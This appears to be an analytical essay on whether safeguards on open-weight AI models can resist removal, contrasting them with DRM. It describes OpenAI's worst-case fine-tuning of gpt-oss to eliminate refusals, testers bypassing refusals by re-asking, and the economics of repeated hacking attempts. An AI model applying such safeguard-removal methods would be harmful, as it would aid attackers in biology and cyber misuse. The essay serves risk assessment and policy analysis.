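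The repository counts are least informative about attacks that few people want to make. Thousands of hobbyists have a reason to remove a model's refusals and publish the result. Far fewer have a reason to collect expert material on pathogens, teach it to a model that never learned it, and post the model online. The difficulty of doing this might keep such models rare, but the surveys of Hugging Face can't show whether it does, because they mainly count models with their refusals removed.

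## Where the older technologies make model protection look too hard

DRM's failures support a much gloomier forecast, that model safeguards will surely fail because they face a stronger attacker than DRM does. Someone usually breaks the protection on a popular film or game and can then spread an unprotected copy to everyone else. A person attacking a released model is in a stronger position, because the developer has handed over every parameter and has no key to withhold.

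Both premises are fair, but the conclusion also assumes that breaking a model's safeguards is like breaking DRM, which gives the attacker something complete that was already on the disc and plainly works. A model may not contain the dangerous knowledge, an attack may restore its abilities only partly, and the attacker may be unable to tell whether its advice is correct. The impossibility theorem doesn't settle the matter either, because it rules out a method that protects every program, not one that blocks a particular ability.

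### What the file has to contain

A studio has to deliver the whole film, because the player decrypts it for the viewer. A developer can publish a useful language model that was never trained on text about a particular virus, and nobody can extract information that the file doesn't contain. The best evidence for this is the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data, although these resisted further training on scientific text much better than further training on test questions.

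Partial filtering of training data may achieve nothing. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) looked for an effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. Once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology. The two were about equally good at general science and mathematics, so gpt-oss should have done worse on biology if halving the data had mattered.

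Halving the number of biology documents in a model's training data still leaves many, and most facts presumably appear in more than one. Casper and colleagues compare this result with other groups' successes and suggest that how well filtering works depends on how developers do it. They conclude from the studies so far that filtering whole fields of science or engineering gives more durable protection than filtering very narrow scientific topics.

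The strongest objection to relying on filtering is that an attacker can still supply the missing facts through the prompt or a search tool. The gpt-oss study supports this objection: Wallace and colleagues gave the model a web browser and attribute most of its improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. But the attacker then depends on what the browser can find, and some laboratory knowledge isn't online.

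### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues at the company wanted to know the worst that someone could do with it. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker could train the model much further but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

They attacked the model themselves, using OpenAI's best internal methods for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and it kept its general abilities, so this part of the protection failed, consistent with the pessimistic forecast.

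Next, they tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it to use the browser and gave it public and internal datasets. In early tests, it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another model, o3, plant errors in real procedures for it to find. For hacking, they used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text.

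| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests | A slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3, a closed model | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the rest; about equal on tests run with SecureBio | Equal or worse |
| Compared with human experts | Better at long written answers, worse at finding mistakes in procedures | No human comparison |

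OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

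The company was judging its own product, although SecureBio, a non-profit, helped with some of the tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, and that better tools or further training on the filtered documents might have produced a more dangerous model. They did not treat rival open-weight models the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models.

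The study is poor evidence that safeguards resist attack, because the refusals were easy to overcome. The limit on the attacker was the model's own ability. DRM has no equivalent limit, since someone who removes the encryption from a film always gets a complete film.

### Getting part of an ability back

Someone who works out 64 of the 128 bits in a film's key can't watch any of the film until they find the rest, and then they can watch all of it. An AI model's ability, by contrast, can be partly present and partly useful.

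Hacking tests show this best. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best models reached the last stage, running code of their choice on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 made some progress but never reached that stage.

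Nobody had removed these abilities from Kimi K3 and then restored them, so the results show only that an incomplete ability can leave an attacker well short of the goal. The relearning experiments by Deeb and Roger, O'Brien's group and Rosati's group did restore lost knowledge, but they mostly used multiple-choice questions to measure this, so they can't show how far a partly restored model would get through a long task.

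Repeated attempts can make up for part of the shortfall. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. If its true chance of success is 10% and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.1)ᵏ,

which passes 90% at 22 attempts. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt with another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, cost about $46. At that price, 22 attempts would cost roughly $1,000. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. They think this could be practical for a well-resourced attacker who is searching public code for flaws in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

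An attacker could also keep training a partly restored model, and Z.AI's recent models show how much further training can add. Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), said, "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking that NIST had seen, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

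Wallace and colleagues got far less from further training. Besides reinforcement learning, they tried training the model on successful solutions and having it choose the best of several possible next actions, but no method added more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising ideas too early, problems that had little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in such general skills, so another 264 puzzles added little. To fix those weaknesses, an attacker would need resources closer to those of a company like Z.AI. But if such a company publishes an improved model, the attacker can use it without doing that training.

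### Knowing whether the answer is right

Anyone who decrypts a film can tell whether the key was right, because the wrong key produces noise instead of a picture. A model with incomplete knowledge of a subject can give wrong answers that are as fluent as its correct ones, so someone untrained in that subject may remove a safeguard, get a detailed answer and have no way of knowing whether it would work.

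This matters most for long procedures, because one bad step can ruin the result. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%. A novice with a faulty procedure also wouldn't know which step to fix.

A direct test would give novices advice from altered models and measure how often they noticed the mistakes. Wallace and colleagues tested models rather than novices, and they say their comparison ignores factors such as how often each model makes things up. Their study offers some indirect evidence, though. One of the biology tests involves finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and an expert needed to get only 54% right to reach the 80th percentile of the experts tested. If specialists miss that many mistakes in written procedures,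 novices would probably miss more.

An attacker could hire an expert to check the answers, and a government weapons programme would already have experts. The experts could also test the procedure in a laboratory, which reveals mistakes that are hard to see on paper. This is a good objection, but it applies to fewer attackers, and they need the model's help less. Checking is also harder to share than an altered model, because an expert has to check each new answer.

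A novice might instead ask the model the same question many times and trust the most common answer. Wallace and colleagues tried this on two of their biology tests, and it didn't improve the scores. Repetition helps only if the model's mistakes vary, and a model that has misunderstood something may repeat the same mistake every time.

Hackers have much less trouble checking whether an attempt worked. A program can often detect whether an attack has given them control of a computer, so hundreds of attempts at a hacking challenge can be worthwhile even if nearly all fail. A novice who gets hundreds of answers about a laboratory procedure may still not know which are right.

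### Why hacking is harder to block than biology

Developers can leave much of the specialised biology that worries them out of the training data without ruining a general-purpose model. Doing the same for hacking is much harder, because finding flaws in a program requires the same skills as writing and repairing programs. A developer who filtered out everything useful to a hacker would have a model few programmers wanted. Z.AI titled its announcement of GLM-5.3 "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", which suggests the company regards the hacking ability as a by-product of training the model to program.

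The gloomy forecast is close to the truth for hacking, but because there is often hardly any safeguard to break, rather than because attackers are good at breaking safeguards. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in OpenAI's hacking tests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mostly when asked to take programs apart, and the testers got past this by asking again. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks set by Irregular, an AI security company.

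AISI's July study measured this ability in these models with 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that require more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months.

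On the simulated networks, the open-weight models were further behind. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether the models stopped because they lacked a hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, so a model that does well on them might still fail against a well-run company.

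Low prices also help attackers. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents on tasks that cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from these results. In biology, developers have a better chance of limiting what a model knows, but they still have to make the attempt. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation in which the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in both hacking and biology. The model refused none of the biology tasks, which covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison.

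### The ceiling set by other models

A studio's film has no exact substitute, so someone who wants to see it has to get a copy of that film. A person looking for help with a weapon doesn't care which model provides it. They will alter a protected model only if that is the cheapest way to get the help. Their cost is therefore

C = min(A, B, T),

where A is the cost of altering the protected model, B is the cost of getting equally good help from another model, and T is the cost of training a new one. Suppose that altering a model costs $10 million but a comparable model without safeguards costs $500 to run. The attacker pays $500, and the developer would gain nothing by raising A to $20 million.

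This ceiling limits both what a safeguard can achieve and how strong it has to be. A developer only needs to make alteration more expensive than the attacker's next best option, not impossible. Judging DRM only by whether its locks were eventually broken overlooks this kind of success. The ceiling is low for an ordinary open-weight model with many rivals, and highest for one that can do something no other available model can.

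Closed models are among the alternatives, but their developers can make them harder to misuse. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. An attacker who can't register, or doesn't want to leave a record, has to look for an open-weight model instead.

Freely available models have become much better at cyberattacks since OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025. In that study, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, another simulated network attack, once in ten attempts. The networks were different, so the two results don't measure progress exactly, but other evaluations also show improvement. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes freely available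 models as "extremely useful in orchestrating various offensive cybersecurity tasks". CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

GLM-5.3 went further, though estimates of how far it trails the best closed models vary with the test. NIST estimates the gap at about four months, according to The Straits Times. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for the company's restricted Mythos model. Irregular found a much larger difference on longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical assessment.

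Making gpt-oss harder to alter would therefore do little to stop hackers now, because they could use GLM-5.3. The 2025 finding that gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's High level is also weak evidence about newer open-weight models. Developers of models as capable as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 need to run worst-case tests on those models rather than rely on results from weaker ones.

Developers can also use the ceiling as an excuse. A developer can truthfully say that its new model is only slightly more dangerous than the ones already available, and the next developer can say the same. If ten releases each raise the best score on some dangerous task by three points, the total increase is 30 points, although no single release seemed to matter much. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and say developers should consider a model's absolute risk as well as what it adds to existing models. Safeguards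 can also raise the ceiling, but only if the developers of all comparable models use them, because an attacker can choose the least protected one.

Closed models have since moved further ahead. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a much better defended simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but nobody responding to the attack. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar skill will appear in 2027, although AISI warned in July that the gap might change. A safeguard on the first such model could be unusually valuable until another developer released an equally capable model without one.
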